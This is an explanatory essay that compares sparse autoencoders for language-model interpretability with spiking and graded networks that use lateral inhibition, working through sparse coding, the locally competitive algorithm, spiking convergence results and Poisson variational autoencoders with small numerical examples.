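# Lateral inhibition in spiking networks and the features that sparse autoencoders find

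## Spiking neurons, sparse autoencoders and the question

In lateral inhibition, active nerve cells suppress other cells in the same layer. This occurs in many sensory systems and in the cortex, and it helps keep activity sparse, so that only a few cells fire at any moment. Engineers build the same mechanism into spiking neural networks, computer models whose units communicate through brief pulses as real neurons do. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also produces sparse activity, but by a different method and for a different purpose. Researchers train this small network on the internal activity of a language model, hoping to break that activity into parts that people can understand.

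Sparse autoencoders and spiking networks with lateral inhibition both describe an input with a handful of active units. The question is whether they find the same features and, where they differ, which method's units are more independent and easier for people to interpret. Many models use inhibition without spikes, and much of the strongest evidence comes from them, so a good result for inhibition does not by itself establish the same result for spiking networks.

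### Features and superposition

A layer's activity is a list of numbers, one per neuron, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and it is usually modeled as a direction in that space. When the property is present, the activity moves some distance along that direction.

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three features of a text: being in French, being about law, and being a recipe. Let French have the direction (1, 0), law (0, 1) and recipe (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron responds to French texts and recipes, and the second to legal texts and recipes. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A monosemantic unit responds to just one concept that a person can name.

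Superposition means packing more features than dimensions into one activity space, which makes some of the features' directions overlap. In the example, the recipe direction has an overlap (a dot product) of 0.6 with French and 0.8 with law. An activity of (0.6, 0.8) could therefore come from a recipe, or from a French legal text with French at strength 0.6 and law at 0.8. Two numbers are not enough to determine the strengths of three features without a further assumption. If few features are present at once, a recipe is the better guess because it requires one feature rather than two.

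That assumption lets many more features fit in the same number of dimensions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million possible features, of which a hundred are active at a time. Ignoring constant factors, a nonlinear method can recover the active features from about 920 dimensions, while a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical language model layer has 4,096, which is enough for the nonlinear method but not for the linear one.

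The idea that language models use superposition is less settled than its popularity suggests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, still classes superposition as a hypothesis. It predicts polysemantic neurons, but these can also appear in networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

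### Sparse coding

Sparse coding turns the preference for few features into a calculation. Write x for the activity and Φ for the dictionary, the set of feature directions, with one column for each direction. A single direction is an atom. Write a for the latents, the numbers that give the strength of each atom. For each input, sparse coding looks for the latents that make this quantity as small as possible:

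½‖x − Φa‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term is the squared error left after rebuilding x from the atoms. The second is the sum of the latents' sizes multiplied by λ. With λ at 0.1, the two terms total 0.095 for the best reconstruction of (0.6, 0.8) as a recipe and 0.13 for the best reconstruction as French law, so minimizing the total selects the recipe. The recipe latent has a strength of 0.9 instead of its true value of 1, because the second term also reduces the latent that remains active. Interpretability researchers call this shrinkage, and several SAE designs exist mainly to get rid of it.

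Finding the minimum usually takes repeated updates. A standard algorithm, ISTA, starts with every latent at zero. In each update, it moves every latent a little in the direction that reduces the error, subtracts a small fixed amount and sets any negative result to zero. In the example, a step size of one half gives latents of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45 after the first update, so all three features appear to be present. The recipe latent then rises while the other two fall, and after several dozen updates only the recipe latent is above zero. The French and law latents fall because each update depends on the remaining error, and the recipe latent already accounts for most of the input that had raised them. This drop in support for one feature because another accounts for the evidence is called explaining away. Computing latents through updates in which they influence one another is called iterative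 inference.

All this assumes that the dictionary is known. When it isn't, the algorithm alternates between inferring latents with the current atoms and adjusting the atoms to reduce the remaining error. The procedure began as a theory of the brain. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied it to photographs of natural scenes, and Barez and colleagues recount that the results matched the behaviour of cells in the primary visual cortex surprisingly well. Neuroscientists have since used the objective to describe what competing neurons might be computing, and SAEs inherit it too.

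### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE keeps the objective and drops the repeated updates. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, a release of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 language models, give the standard equations. In the notation used above they are:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. For each latent, it takes a weighted sum of the activity, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ, often the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activity as x̂. The columns of W_dec are the atoms. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁, which is the sparse coding objective apart from a factor of a half. Designers usually fix the atoms at length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty λ‖a‖₁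 by shrinking the latents and lengthening the atoms to match.

SAEs typically have many more latents than their input has dimensions. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) used between 16,384 and 524,288 latents for 2,304-dimensional activity from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, Google's small open model. A single feedforward step is very convenient at such sizes, and Barez and colleagues argue that solving a new optimisation problem for every input does not scale to modern language models. That claim is probably too strong by now, since Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran iterative inference on the same layer with 16,384 atoms.

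In the example, the recipe atom is a positive mixture of the French and law atoms, so any weighted sum the one-pass encoder uses to detect recipes must also respond to French or law. A threshold can suppress that response when the French or law feature is weak, but a strong enough feature will exceed any threshold and activate the recipe latent by mistake. Iterative inference avoids this error because the latents affect one another before the answer is final.

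The main SAE variants differ in how they keep the latents sparse. The last column of the table uses a distinction from Vafaii and colleagues.

| Variant | Rule | Do other latents decide whether a latent is active? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Training charges for the total size of the latents | No |
| TopK | Only the k largest latents stay active for each input | Yes |
| BatchTopK | In a batch of B inputs, the B × k largest values stay, so some inputs use more than k and some fewer | In training only; a fixed threshold takes over afterwards |
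| JumpReLU | Each latent keeps its full value above its own learned threshold and is zero below it; training charges for the number of active latents | No |
| Matryoshka | Dictionaries nest like the Russian dolls, and the smaller ones must rebuild the input without help from the rest | As in BatchTopK, its usual partner |

TopK SAEs do have a crude form of competition, which keeps the largest values however much their atoms overlap. If the encoder used the atoms as its weights, the input (0.6, 0.8) would give 0.6 for French, 0.8 for law and 1 for recipe. TopK would keep only recipe with k = 1, but with k = 2 it would also keep law, even though recipe already accounts for the whole input.

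### Spiking neurons and inhibition

A unit in an SAE outputs a number. A spiking neuron outputs pulses over time, and the simplest widely used model of one is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Neuronal Dynamics' *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, part of an online textbook, describes its voltage u with one equation:

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R I(t)

Here I(t) is the input current, from other neurons or an experimenter's electrode, and R is the electrical resistance of the cell membrane. Current pushes the voltage up. The leak term, −(u − u_rest), pulls it back towards its resting value at a pace set by τ, typically about ten milliseconds. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and the voltage drops at once to a reset value, then starts to climb again. The model ignores the shape of the spike because spikes from one neuron all look much alike, so only their number and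 timing can carry information.

Suppose such a cell receives a steady current, measured in units where a current of 1 would only just bring the voltage to threshold, and its voltage resets to the resting value after each spike. With τ at 10 milliseconds, a current of 1.5 produces a spike about every 11 milliseconds. If inhibition cuts the current to 1.1, the interval grows to 24 milliseconds, and at 0.9 the neuron never fires. The leak and threshold together turn moderate suppression into complete silence, much as a ReLU turns a negative sum into zero.

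Comparing a spiking network with an SAE requires converting both the network's input and its output. *A Practical Guide to Tuning Spiking Neuronal Dynamics* (Gebhardt, Ororbia and colleagues, 2025) explains that a fixed input such as an image must first become a stream of spikes, for instance by treating each pixel's brightness as the probability of a spike at each time step. The network then runs for some period, and each neuron outputs a string of ones and zeros. To get a single number to compare with an SAE latent, one has to compute it from that string, perhaps by counting spikes over a window. The choice of window and coding scheme can affect how sparse and how noisy the features look.

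Models implement lateral inhibition in different ways. *Reducing ANN-SNN Conversion Error via Residual Membrane Potential Alignment* (2026) takes as representative a spiking scheme in which a neuron that fires lowers its neighbours' voltages immediately. *Training Deep Normalization-Free Spiking Neural Networks with Lateral Inhibition* (2025) stays closer to anatomy and gives each layer a separate population of inhibitory neurons, one for every four excitatory ones. Their inhibition has a subtractive part, which takes current away, and a divisive part, which scales the response down. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) uses an ordinary layer without spikes, in which a single fixed number controls how much active units reduce one another's values.

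Which units inhibit each other matters as much as how strongly they do it. In sparse coding, inhibition between two latents depends on how much they overlap. The recipe latent suppresses law by 0.8 times its own value and French by 0.6 times, while French and law don't overlap and so don't inhibit each other. Inhibition that depends on position in the layer, or that is the same for every pair of units, need not match this pattern. Winner-take-all is the extreme case, where inhibition is so strong that only one unit stays active. The k-winner form leaves k units active, and TopK does the same in an SAE without spikes or inhibitory cells.

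Inhibition also doesn't account for every selective response in the brain. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* cites a review of the cortex in which Priebe and Ferster (2008) argue that some of the selectivity usually attributed to lateral inhibition can arise from feedforward wiring, the spike threshold and other nonlinearities in the response. The same problem applies to artificial networks, where a layer with inhibition also has thresholds and a learning rule. Only an experiment that removes the inhibition and keeps the rest can show which of them produced the features.

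### Sparse, independent and interpretable

Sparsity does not guarantee independence, and independence does not guarantee interpretability, though papers often present each as implying the next. The word "sparse" also has two meanings.

Population sparseness means that few units are active for any one input, while lifetime sparseness means that each unit is active for few inputs. Suppose a layer has a hundred units and exactly five respond to each input. If all units respond equally often, each is active five per cent of the time and the layer is sparse in both senses. If the same five respond to every input, population sparseness is unchanged, but those five have no lifetime sparseness and the other ninety-five never respond. A layer can also have lifetime sparseness without population sparseness, as when all hundred units stay silent for nineteen inputs and then fire together for the twentieth.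 TopK and winner-take-all fix the number of active units per input, but this alone does not distribute activity across the units.

Two units are decorrelated when their correlation is zero, and independent when knowing everything about one gives no information about the other, which is a much stronger condition. Strong competition can remove almost all the correlation between units while making them highly dependent, because only one can win. In a winner-take-all network of a hundred units that each win equally often, the correlation between any two is about −0.01, but if one unit is active, the other ninety-nine must be silent.

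Interpretability depends on human understanding. In *Position*, a paper on what SAEs are good for, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) call a unit interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, and they specify concepts with descriptions in ordinary language. A unit for "this text is in English" would easily meet this definition, even though it would be active on most of the web. A unit that fires on only one text in ten thousand would fail if those texts had nothing evident in common. Peng and colleagues report that forcing an SAE to be sparse often gives latents that stand for one concept, but this is an observation about trained SAEs, not part of the definition of sparsity. Barez and colleagues add that a network may use concepts for which people have no words. A latent could then match a feature the network really uses even though no one could label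 it, whatever test of interpretability they applied.

### Where the views part

One view is that inhibition performs the inference that an SAE only approximates. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives the best sparse code and arrives at a ReLU layer whose units inhibit each other, as in an older neural model, the locally competitive algorithm. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as a one-pass approximation to sparse coding. Vafaii, Olshausen and colleagues prove, for a simple model of the data, that when a feature's atom partly overlaps another, no fixed function of a single weighted sum of the input can give the exact probability that the feature is present.

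Sceptics reply that competition between units guarantees little beyond sparsity, and can make the features worse even as it makes the activity look cleaner. They argue that if only one unit can respond to each input, training favours units that match whole inputs. The layer may then learn one template for French legal texts, where an SAE would have one latent for French and another for law.

The remaining view is that a one-pass encoder is good enough and that the quality of the dictionary matters more. Its best evidence comes from Barin-Pacela and colleagues. They replaced the encoders of trained SAEs with iterative inference on the same atoms and saw no meaningful improvement, but the same inference with the true atoms recovered the features almost perfectly. This is good evidence that the dictionary matters more, but weaker evidence that a one-pass encoder is good enough, since the SAEs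 in those experiments also fell short at inference, and a bad dictionary would hide the benefit of a better inference method.

According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, a one-pass encoder can give exactly the optimal code if no two atoms have a positive overlap, but that condition permits at most two features per dimension. For the Gemma layer above, the limit would be 4,608 features, while the smallest dictionary that Vafaii and colleagues trained has 16,384 latents. Beyond the limit, the encoder only approximates the optimal code, and experiments are needed to measure how far it falls short.

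The camps are also closer than you would expect from their slogans. David Klindt co-wrote both the Vafaii and the Barin-Pacela papers, and Vafaii and colleagues cite the encoder-swapping result as a reason to change how the dictionary learns as well as how the latents compete.

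## The case that inhibition computes what a sparse autoencoder approximates

The sparse coding objective defines the best latents for an input but doesn't specify how to find them. In 2008 Christopher Rozell and colleagues proposed the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), a layer of leaky units that inhibit one another. The inhibition, including the strength of each connection, follows from the objective, and removing the inhibition leaves the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. This argument is hard to dispute for a fixed dictionary, but it doesn't show that inhibition finds the true features or that a network with inhibition learns better atoms.

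### From the objective to the circuit

Take the objective ½‖x − Φa‖² + λ‖a‖₁, with atoms of length one and latents that cannot be negative. At the minimum, a tiny change to an active latent must leave the total unchanged. For latent i, with atom φᵢ, this gives

φᵢ·x − Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ) aⱼ = λ

The sum covers every latent, including i, whose overlap with itself is 1. Taking latent i out of the sum and rearranging gives

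aᵢ = [φᵢ·x − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (φᵢ·φⱼ) aⱼ] − λ

The condition is looser for a latent at zero. The quantity in brackets, which we call uᵢ, must not exceed λ, because otherwise raising the latent would lower the total. Together, the two conditions mean that the latent equals uᵢ − λ when uᵢ is above λ, and zero otherwise.

Each uᵢ depends on the other latents, so this rule doesn't give the answer in one step. LCA treats uᵢ as the voltage of a leaky unit and lets it drift towards the value it ought to have:

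τu̇ = Φᵀx − u − (ΦᵀΦ − I)a

Here u̇ is the rate at which the voltages change, and τ is the time constant. The drive Φᵀx measures how well each atom matches the input, and −u is a leak like the one in an integrate-and-fire neuron. The matrix ΦᵀΦ contains the overlap of every pair of atoms, and subtracting the identity matrix I removes each atom's overlap with itself. Unit j therefore inhibits unit i with weight φᵢ·φⱼ. If two atoms point in partly opposite directions, this weight is negative and the units excite each other, so the term is not purely inhibitory.

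For an active unit, the right-hand side of the equation is the downhill slope of the objective, so the objective never rises while the circuit runs. As Barin-Pacela and colleagues note, the problem is also convex (it is known in statistics as the lasso), and under mild conditions it has a single solution. Proving that the circuit always reaches that solution was hard, because the threshold puts kinks in the objective that standard stability theory doesn't allow. Tang, Lin and Davies (2017), in *Sparse Coding by Spiking Neural Networks*, point to major gaps in the early proofs and summarize a repair that one of the three had worked out. The repaired proof shows that the objective falls to its minimum from any starting voltages, and that the circuit converges to the best latents if they are unique.

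Without inhibition, the voltages settle at Φᵀx and the latents become ReLU(Φᵀx − λ), which is an SAE encoder with the atoms as its weights and −λ as its bias. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives the full circuit, including the inhibition, and finds that the optimum also ties the feedforward weights to the atoms. Most SAEs learn their encoder weights separately. According to the paper, this can make up for the missing inhibition in settings only slightly less restrictive than a dictionary of orthogonal atoms.

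LCA doesn't need a connection between every pair of units. *Dictionary Learning with Accumulator Neurons* (Parpart, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) uses an equivalent arrangement with an extra layer that holds the residual, x − Φa. Each active unit subtracts its atom from the input, and all units respond to what is left, whereas an SAE encoder receives only x. For 16,384 atoms in the 2,304-dimensional Gemma layer, a table of the overlaps between all pairs would have about 268 million entries, while the dictionary has 38 million.

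### Three atoms worked through

The French, law and recipe atoms from earlier, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), show where inhibition helps and where it fails. The inhibitory weights are again 0.6 between recipe and French and 0.8 between recipe and law, and λ is 0.2. The table lists latents in the order French, law, recipe, followed by the value of the objective.

| Input | True source | One thresholded projection | With inhibition |
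|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | Recipe at strength 1 | (0.4, 0.6, 0.8), total 0.496 | (0, 0, 0.8), total 0.18 |
| (1, 1) | French and law, each at strength 1 | (0.8, 0.8, 1.2), total 0.984 | (0.125, 0, 1.125), total 0.275 |

For the recipe, the projection activates all three latents. Together they rebuild the input as (0.88, 1.24), which is far too large because the encoder has counted the same evidence several times. With inhibition, a recipe latent of 0.8 lowers the French voltage by 0.48 to 0.12 and the law voltage by 0.64 to 0.16. Both are below the threshold of 0.2, so only the recipe latent stays active.

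This takes time. If all voltages start at zero and τ is ten milliseconds, the recipe latent becomes active first, soon followed by law and French, which peak at about 0.23 and 0.13. Those two then slowly decline, French going silent after about 75 milliseconds and law after about 100, which leaves only recipe active. At 20 milliseconds all three are active, much as in the one-pass answer, but with smaller values.

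The second input is a French legal text, and here inhibition gives a clean, sparse but wrong answer. The recipe latent is strongly active, the French latent is weakly active, and the law latent stays at zero even though law is present. The circuit has not malfunctioned, because this answer has a total loss of 0.275, while the best reconstruction from French and law alone, with both latents at 0.8, has a loss of 0.36. The input points almost exactly along the recipe atom, so one large recipe latent gives a lower loss than two medium ones.

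Weakening the penalty doesn't fix this. As λ shrinks to zero, the answer tends to (0.25, 0, 1.25), which reconstructs the input perfectly with latents that sum to 1.5, while the true latents sum to 2. Counting active latents instead of summing their sizes doesn't help either, since both explanations use two. To get the right answer, the model would need to encode that French and law often occur together, or that recipes rarely come with a trace of French. The sparse coding penalty can't encode this because it penalizes each latent separately.

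Explaining away by inhibition finds the explanation that minimizes the objective. That explanation is the true one only when the atoms are right, few features are active, and the features' overlaps don't give a false explanation a lower objective value, as they do here.

### What a trained encoder can undo

The thresholded projection in the table is a weak comparison, because a real SAE learns its encoder weights. Suppose the dictionary had only law and recipe, and call the two numbers in the input x₁ and x₂. The encoder could then compute law as x₂ − (4/3)x₁ and recipe as (5/3)x₁. A legal text, (0, 1), gives 1 for law and 0 for recipe. A recipe gives 0 for law and 1 for recipe, and the encoder recovers any mixture of the two exactly. The weight of −4/3 acts as inhibition by subtracting the part of x₂ that a recipe would explain.

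The same method works for any set of linearly independent atoms, meaning that none is a mixture of the others. Overlap alone is therefore no reason to reject one-pass encoders. When atoms outnumber dimensions, they can't all be independent, and no linear encoder can recover every set of latents. Adding a ReLU fixes some cases. A French latent with weights (1, −0.75) gives 1 for a French text and 0 for a recipe, and the ReLU sets its negative response to law to zero. But on the French legal text (1, 1) it gives only 0.25, the same underestimate that inhibition reaches as λ goes to zero. No choice of weights makes a recipe latent respond to recipes but not to French or law, for the reason given earlier.

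Small overlaps can add up at the scale of a language model. If the atoms in the Gemma layer pointed in random directions, two of them would typically overlap by only about 0.02. But with a hundred latents active at strength 1, every other latent would receive random interference of about 0.2. An encoder that used the atoms as weights, with a threshold of 0.5, would detect nearly all of the hundred active latents, but it would also wrongly switch on about 130 of the other latents, out of 16,384 in total. Trained weights can reduce that number, and real atoms are not random. Some are nearly orthogonal, while those for closely related features overlap heavily. Still, this rough estimate suggests that an encoder can make errors even when no two atoms are as close as law and recipe.

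Barin-Pacela and colleagues give a related reason why this should matter to interpretability researchers: if the latents are wrong, the attribution of features is wrong too, however well the SAE reconstructs its input. In the first row of the table, for example, if a trained decoder scaled the three atoms down, the reconstruction could look reasonably good even though two of the three reported features were absent.

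### The same computation in spikes

In LCA, an active unit continuously sends its neighbours a number. Cortical neurons send spikes, so the argument applies to the brain only if spikes can perform the same computation. Shapero and colleagues first proposed a spiking version of LCA, and Tang and colleagues analysed it.

Each neuron in their model has an input current and a potential. The potential accumulates the current minus a constant λ. When it reaches 1, the neuron fires and its potential returns to 0. A spike from neuron j immediately lowers the current of neuron i by φᵢ·φⱼ, and this effect then decays exponentially. The latent is the neuron's firing rate, measured in spikes per time constant of that decay.

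For the recipe input, the three currents start at 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so after subtracting λ the potentials climb at rates of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The recipe neuron reaches threshold first, after 1.25 units of time, and its spike cuts the current to law by 0.8 and to French by 0.6. Their potentials fall, partly recover and fall again with each further recipe spike. Law gets to about 94 per cent of the threshold, but neither it nor French ever fires. The recipe neuron fires every 1.25 units, a rate of 0.8, which equals the latent that LCA finds. In the graded version, by contrast, law and French were active for a while before inhibition silenced them.

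Tang and colleagues prove that such rates converge to the sparse coding solution. They first average each neuron's current over time. These averages obey the LCA equation, apart from an extra term that shrinks as time passes. Over any period, a neuron's average current minus λ equals its firing rate plus its leftover potential divided by the length of the period. For a neuron that keeps firing, the leftover potential stays bounded, so its contribution goes to zero as the period grows. The rates and average currents then satisfy the same conditions as an LCA circuit at rest, which are the conditions for the best latents.

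The theorem requires that the atoms have length one and no negative entries, and that the best latents be unique. Tang and colleagues also assume that if a neuron keeps firing, the gaps between its spikes never become arbitrarily long. They call this assumption moderate, but acknowledge in an appendix that they could not prove it.

The ban on negative entries is the most serious restriction for sparse autoencoders. It makes every interaction inhibitory, which the proof requires to bound the currents. Atoms in a language model's activation space have entries of both signs, and some pairs have negative inner products. In their image experiments, Tang and colleagues split each pixel into a positive and a negative channel. Splitting SAE dimensions the same way would make the atoms non-negative, but it would also change the problem, because atoms could no longer cancel parts of one another in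 the reconstruction. The theorem therefore shows that spiking networks can solve a version of sparse coding, but leaves open whether they can solve it for a typical SAE dictionary.

The method works well in simulation when its conditions are met. In a three-neuron example, the initial drives are about 1.55, 1.45 and 1.75, and the final rates are 0.684, 0 and 1.217. The second neuron matches the input almost as well as the first, but inhibition silences it after a few spikes because the other two already account for what it represents. A network of 400 neurons, coding an 8 × 8 image patch, came very close to an optimum with eight active latents.

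Tang and colleagues also ran a convolutional version on a single core of an ordinary processor, with up to 582,624 latents, slightly more than the largest Gemma dictionary mentioned earlier. At first it approached the solution faster than FISTA, a leading conventional solver, but its accuracy then levelled off. FISTA reached a sparse solution by starting with many active latents and reducing their number, while the spiking network started with few and added more.

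Such sizes are manageable partly because a convolutional dictionary repeats small filters across the image, and filters that are far apart don't overlap. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) relies on this structure to run LCA on Intel's Loihi 2, a neuromorphic chip (one designed for brain-like networks). Neurons are connected only if their filters overlap, so the connections are few and mostly local. An SAE's atoms have no such layout, and nearly every pair overlaps a little, which would require much denser wiring or a residual layer like that of Parpart and colleagues.

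### What spike counts lose

A firing rate estimated from a spike count becomes exact only over unlimited time. Over a window of T time units, the estimate is the count divided by T, so it can only be a multiple of 1/T. For the French legal text, LCA gives the French latent a value of 0.125, which corresponds to one spike every eight time units, or every 80 milliseconds with a time constant of ten milliseconds. A 50-millisecond window would contain one French spike or none, so the estimate would be 0.2 or 0. Short windows affect weak latents most and make them look sparser than they are.

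Tang and colleagues compared several ways of reading values out of the network. Counting spikes from the start is closest to the theory, but a neuron that fires once early on and then stops keeps a small positive rate for a long time. Ignoring the early period removes this leftover rate and gave the fastest initial progress. Thresholding the average current reached high accuracy soonest, but it requires access to the neuron's internal state. A fading average of recent spikes is easy to build in hardware, but it was less accurate and has no convergence proof.

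Simulating the network in fixed time steps adds further error, because a spike can fire up to one step late. In the 400-neuron network, raising the step from 0.001 to 0.01 made the objective two digits less accurate and cut the computation by a factor of a thousand. Tang and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile for machine learning, where two or three correct digits are often enough.

Parpart and colleagues measured the loss on small colour photographs. Their accumulator neurons round the intended output to a whole number of spikes and carry the rounding error into the next time step. For example, a neuron that should output 0.5 fires on every other step if each spike counts as 1. The network moves gradually from graded output towards intermittent spikes as the value of each spike increases.

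Parpart and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,840 atoms, one with graded LCA and one with spikes that each counted as 4. The graded model had a reconstruction error of 0.0195, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. The spiking model's error was 0.0779, four times as large, but smoothing the spikes over 100 milliseconds reduced it to 0.0167, slightly below the graded model's. They suggest that the improvement may come from the spiking model's slightly denser code, since 2.17 per cent of its latents were active, compared with 1.82 per cent in the graded model. The atoms that the two models learned looked much the same.

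Most of the loss in this experiment therefore came from reading the spikes over too short a time. But the most active neurons fired up to three times in a single time step, which real neurons and the simplest spiking models cannot do, and smoothing a spike train turns it back into a graded signal. The experiment shows that the information can be recovered from the spikes given enough time. A downstream neuron that has to respond within ten milliseconds would get the noisier signal.

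### From one-pass spike counts to spiking inference

The spikes in the models so far are deterministic, while cortical neurons respond variably to the same stimulus. Over short periods, the variance of a neuron's spike count roughly equals its mean, as in a Poisson distribution. *Poisson Variational Autoencoder* (Vafaii, Galor and Yates, 2024) builds this randomness into a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over the latents instead of a single value for each. The encoder outputs firing rates in one pass, the model draws spike counts from Poisson distributions with those rates, and a decoder reconstructs the input from the counts.

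With a linear decoder, this model turns out to be a noisy relative of sparse coding. Write r for the rates. The average squared error is then

‖x − Φr‖² + Σᵢ rᵢ‖φᵢ‖²

The second part penalizes random variation in the counts. If the atoms have length one, it equals the sum of the rates, which is the sparse coding penalty. Training also penalizes departures of each neuron's rate from a learned baseline, which pushes rates down further when the baseline is low. Vafaii and colleagues describe the result as amortized sparse coding. The model is a useful comparison because it has spike counts and sparse activity but no lateral inhibition.

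On patches of natural images, with 512 atoms for 256 pixels, the VAE was about as sparse as LCA. Its average lifetime sparseness was 0.94, against 0.91 for LCA, on a scale where 1 means that a neuron responds to a single image. But its reconstructions were much worse. When Vafaii and colleagues kept the VAE's atoms and replaced its encoder with LCA inference, the reconstructions became almost as good as LCA's. Much of the error therefore came from the encoder rather than the atoms.

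Barin-Pacela and colleagues made the same kind of swap with trained SAEs and saw no meaningful improvement. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns reconstruction error on image patches and the other concerns the recovery of features. The swap in the VAE experiment also removed spike noise along with one-pass inference, because the VAE's counts are random draws while LCA outputs graded numbers. Separating the two effects requires an iterative model that keeps the random spikes.

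Vafaii, Galor and Yates (2024), in *Brain-like variational inference*, built one, the iterative Poisson VAE. It has no encoder network. Each neuron has a voltage u and a firing rate eᵘ, and the voltages change so as to reduce variational free energy, the quantity that a VAE minimizes in training. For this model it is

F = E[½‖x − Φz‖²] + β Σᵢ [eᵘⁱ(uᵢ − u₀ᵢ) − eᵘⁱ + e^(u₀ᵢ)]

Here z stands for the spike counts, E for the average over their random variation, and u₀ for the model's predicted voltages before the input arrives. The sum penalizes departures from those predictions, with weight β.

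To get the dynamics, Vafaii and colleagues differentiate F with respect to each voltage. They estimate the average error from a single draw of spikes, and treat a count as though it rose one for one with its rate. The resulting slope contains a factor of eᵘ, which would make quiet neurons change very slowly. They therefore use the natural gradient, which rescales each step by how strongly the neuron's distribution responds to a change in voltage. For a Poisson neuron that response is also eᵘ, so the two factors cancel:

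u̇ ∝ Φᵀx − ΦᵀΦz − β(u − u₀)

This is almost the LCA equation, with a drive, a leak and inhibition weighted by overlap. Unlike in LCA, spikes carry the inhibition, a neuron also suppresses itself after firing, and an exponential replaces the threshold. The exponential makes inhibition divide a neuron's firing rate. In a single update, the recipe input multiplies the law neuron's firing rate by e^0.8, or about 2.2, and one recipe spike divides it by the same factor. That spike also exactly cancels the input's effect on the French and recipe neurons.

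The derivation is neat, but it is not surprising that it produces lateral inhibition, because expanding the squared error of any linear decoder gives ΦᵀΦ. Vafaii and colleagues show that the same matrix appears in predictive coding, an older theory of the brain whose units exchange graded values. By choosing Poisson neurons and the natural gradient, they derive a version in which neurons influence one another only through spikes. Bruno Olshausen later joined Vafaii and others in extending the approach to language models, in a method called BeFOND.

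### How the spiking model compares

On natural image patches, the iterative Poisson VAE explained 83 per cent of the pixel variance with 77 per cent of its spike counts at zero. Vafaii and colleagues scored each model by its distance from an unattainable ideal, perfect reconstruction with every latent at zero. The iterative Poisson VAE and LCA had statistically indistinguishable scores, and both did better than all the one-pass VAEs, though LCA's results varied more with the settings. When the iterative Poisson VAE reconstructed images from its firing rates instead of its spikes, it scored slightly better than LCA, reconstructing them almost perfectly with more than 60 per cent of latents at zero. The randomness of the spikes evidently reduced its accuracy somewhat but did not prevent good inference.

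The comparison with one-pass models is clearest on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. All models in the table have 512 latents and a linear decoder, and the one-pass models have deep convolutional encoders. Accuracy is the share of digits that a linear classifier trained on the latents labels correctly.

| Latents | Inference | Variance explained | Zeros | Digit accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
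| Poisson | Iterative | 95.1% | 84% | 96.46% | 0.40 million |
| Poisson | One pass | 71.3% | 84% | 97.89% | 6.79 million |
| Gaussian with ReLU | Iterative | 90.6% | 78% | 95.74% | 0.40 million |
| Gaussian with ReLU | One pass | 80.9% | 50% | 95.41% | 6.93 million |
| Gaussian | Iterative | 91.4% | 0% | 92.73% | 0.40 million |
| Gaussian | One pass | 84.1% | 0% | 95.75% | 6.93 million |

The one-pass Poisson model leaves nearly six times as much variance unexplained as the iterative one, even though its encoder is far deeper than an SAE's single layer. Both models produce random spike counts with the same share of zeros, so neither spikes nor sparsity can explain the difference. The iterative model saves memory but not necessarily computation, because almost all its parameters are in a dictionary of 784 pixels by 512 atoms that it reuses at each of 1,000 test steps.

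These results have two weaknesses as evidence for inhibition. First, the one-pass Poisson model had the best digit accuracy in the table, so latents that reconstructed the image more accurately were not more useful for recognizing it. Second, the three-atom argument applies when atoms outnumber dimensions, but the MNIST models had 512 atoms for 784 dimensions, so it can't explain why the one-pass encoder reconstructed those images so poorly. The encoder's training, or the way each model trades firing rates against noise, probably accounts for much of the gap. The natural image patches, with twice as many atoms as pixels, are a better test of the argument, and iterative inference did better there too.

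Iterative inference also handles unfamiliar inputs better. An encoder learns to compute latents for data like its training set, whereas iterative inference works them out anew for each input. Vafaii and colleagues trained models on upright digits, then rotated the test images by up to 180 degrees. The iterative Poisson VAE's reconstructions and digit accuracy hardly deteriorated, while the other models got steadily worse. After training only on digits, it could also reconstruct handwritten characters from Omniglot, which covers many alphabets. These versions used neural networks as decoders instead of a dictionary, so the result supports iterative inference in general more than LCA's particular pattern of inhibition.

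The spiking model also behaves somewhat like visual cortex. Its neurons respond sooner to high-contrast patterns, and its activity keeps getting sparser after the reconstruction has stopped improving, as researchers have observed in mice. It is less certain whether the brain infers features this way. Samuel Gershman and Noah Goodman have argued that it may instead rely on fast, learned, one-pass mappings. Vafaii and colleagues favour iterative inference but allow that the brain may combine the two.

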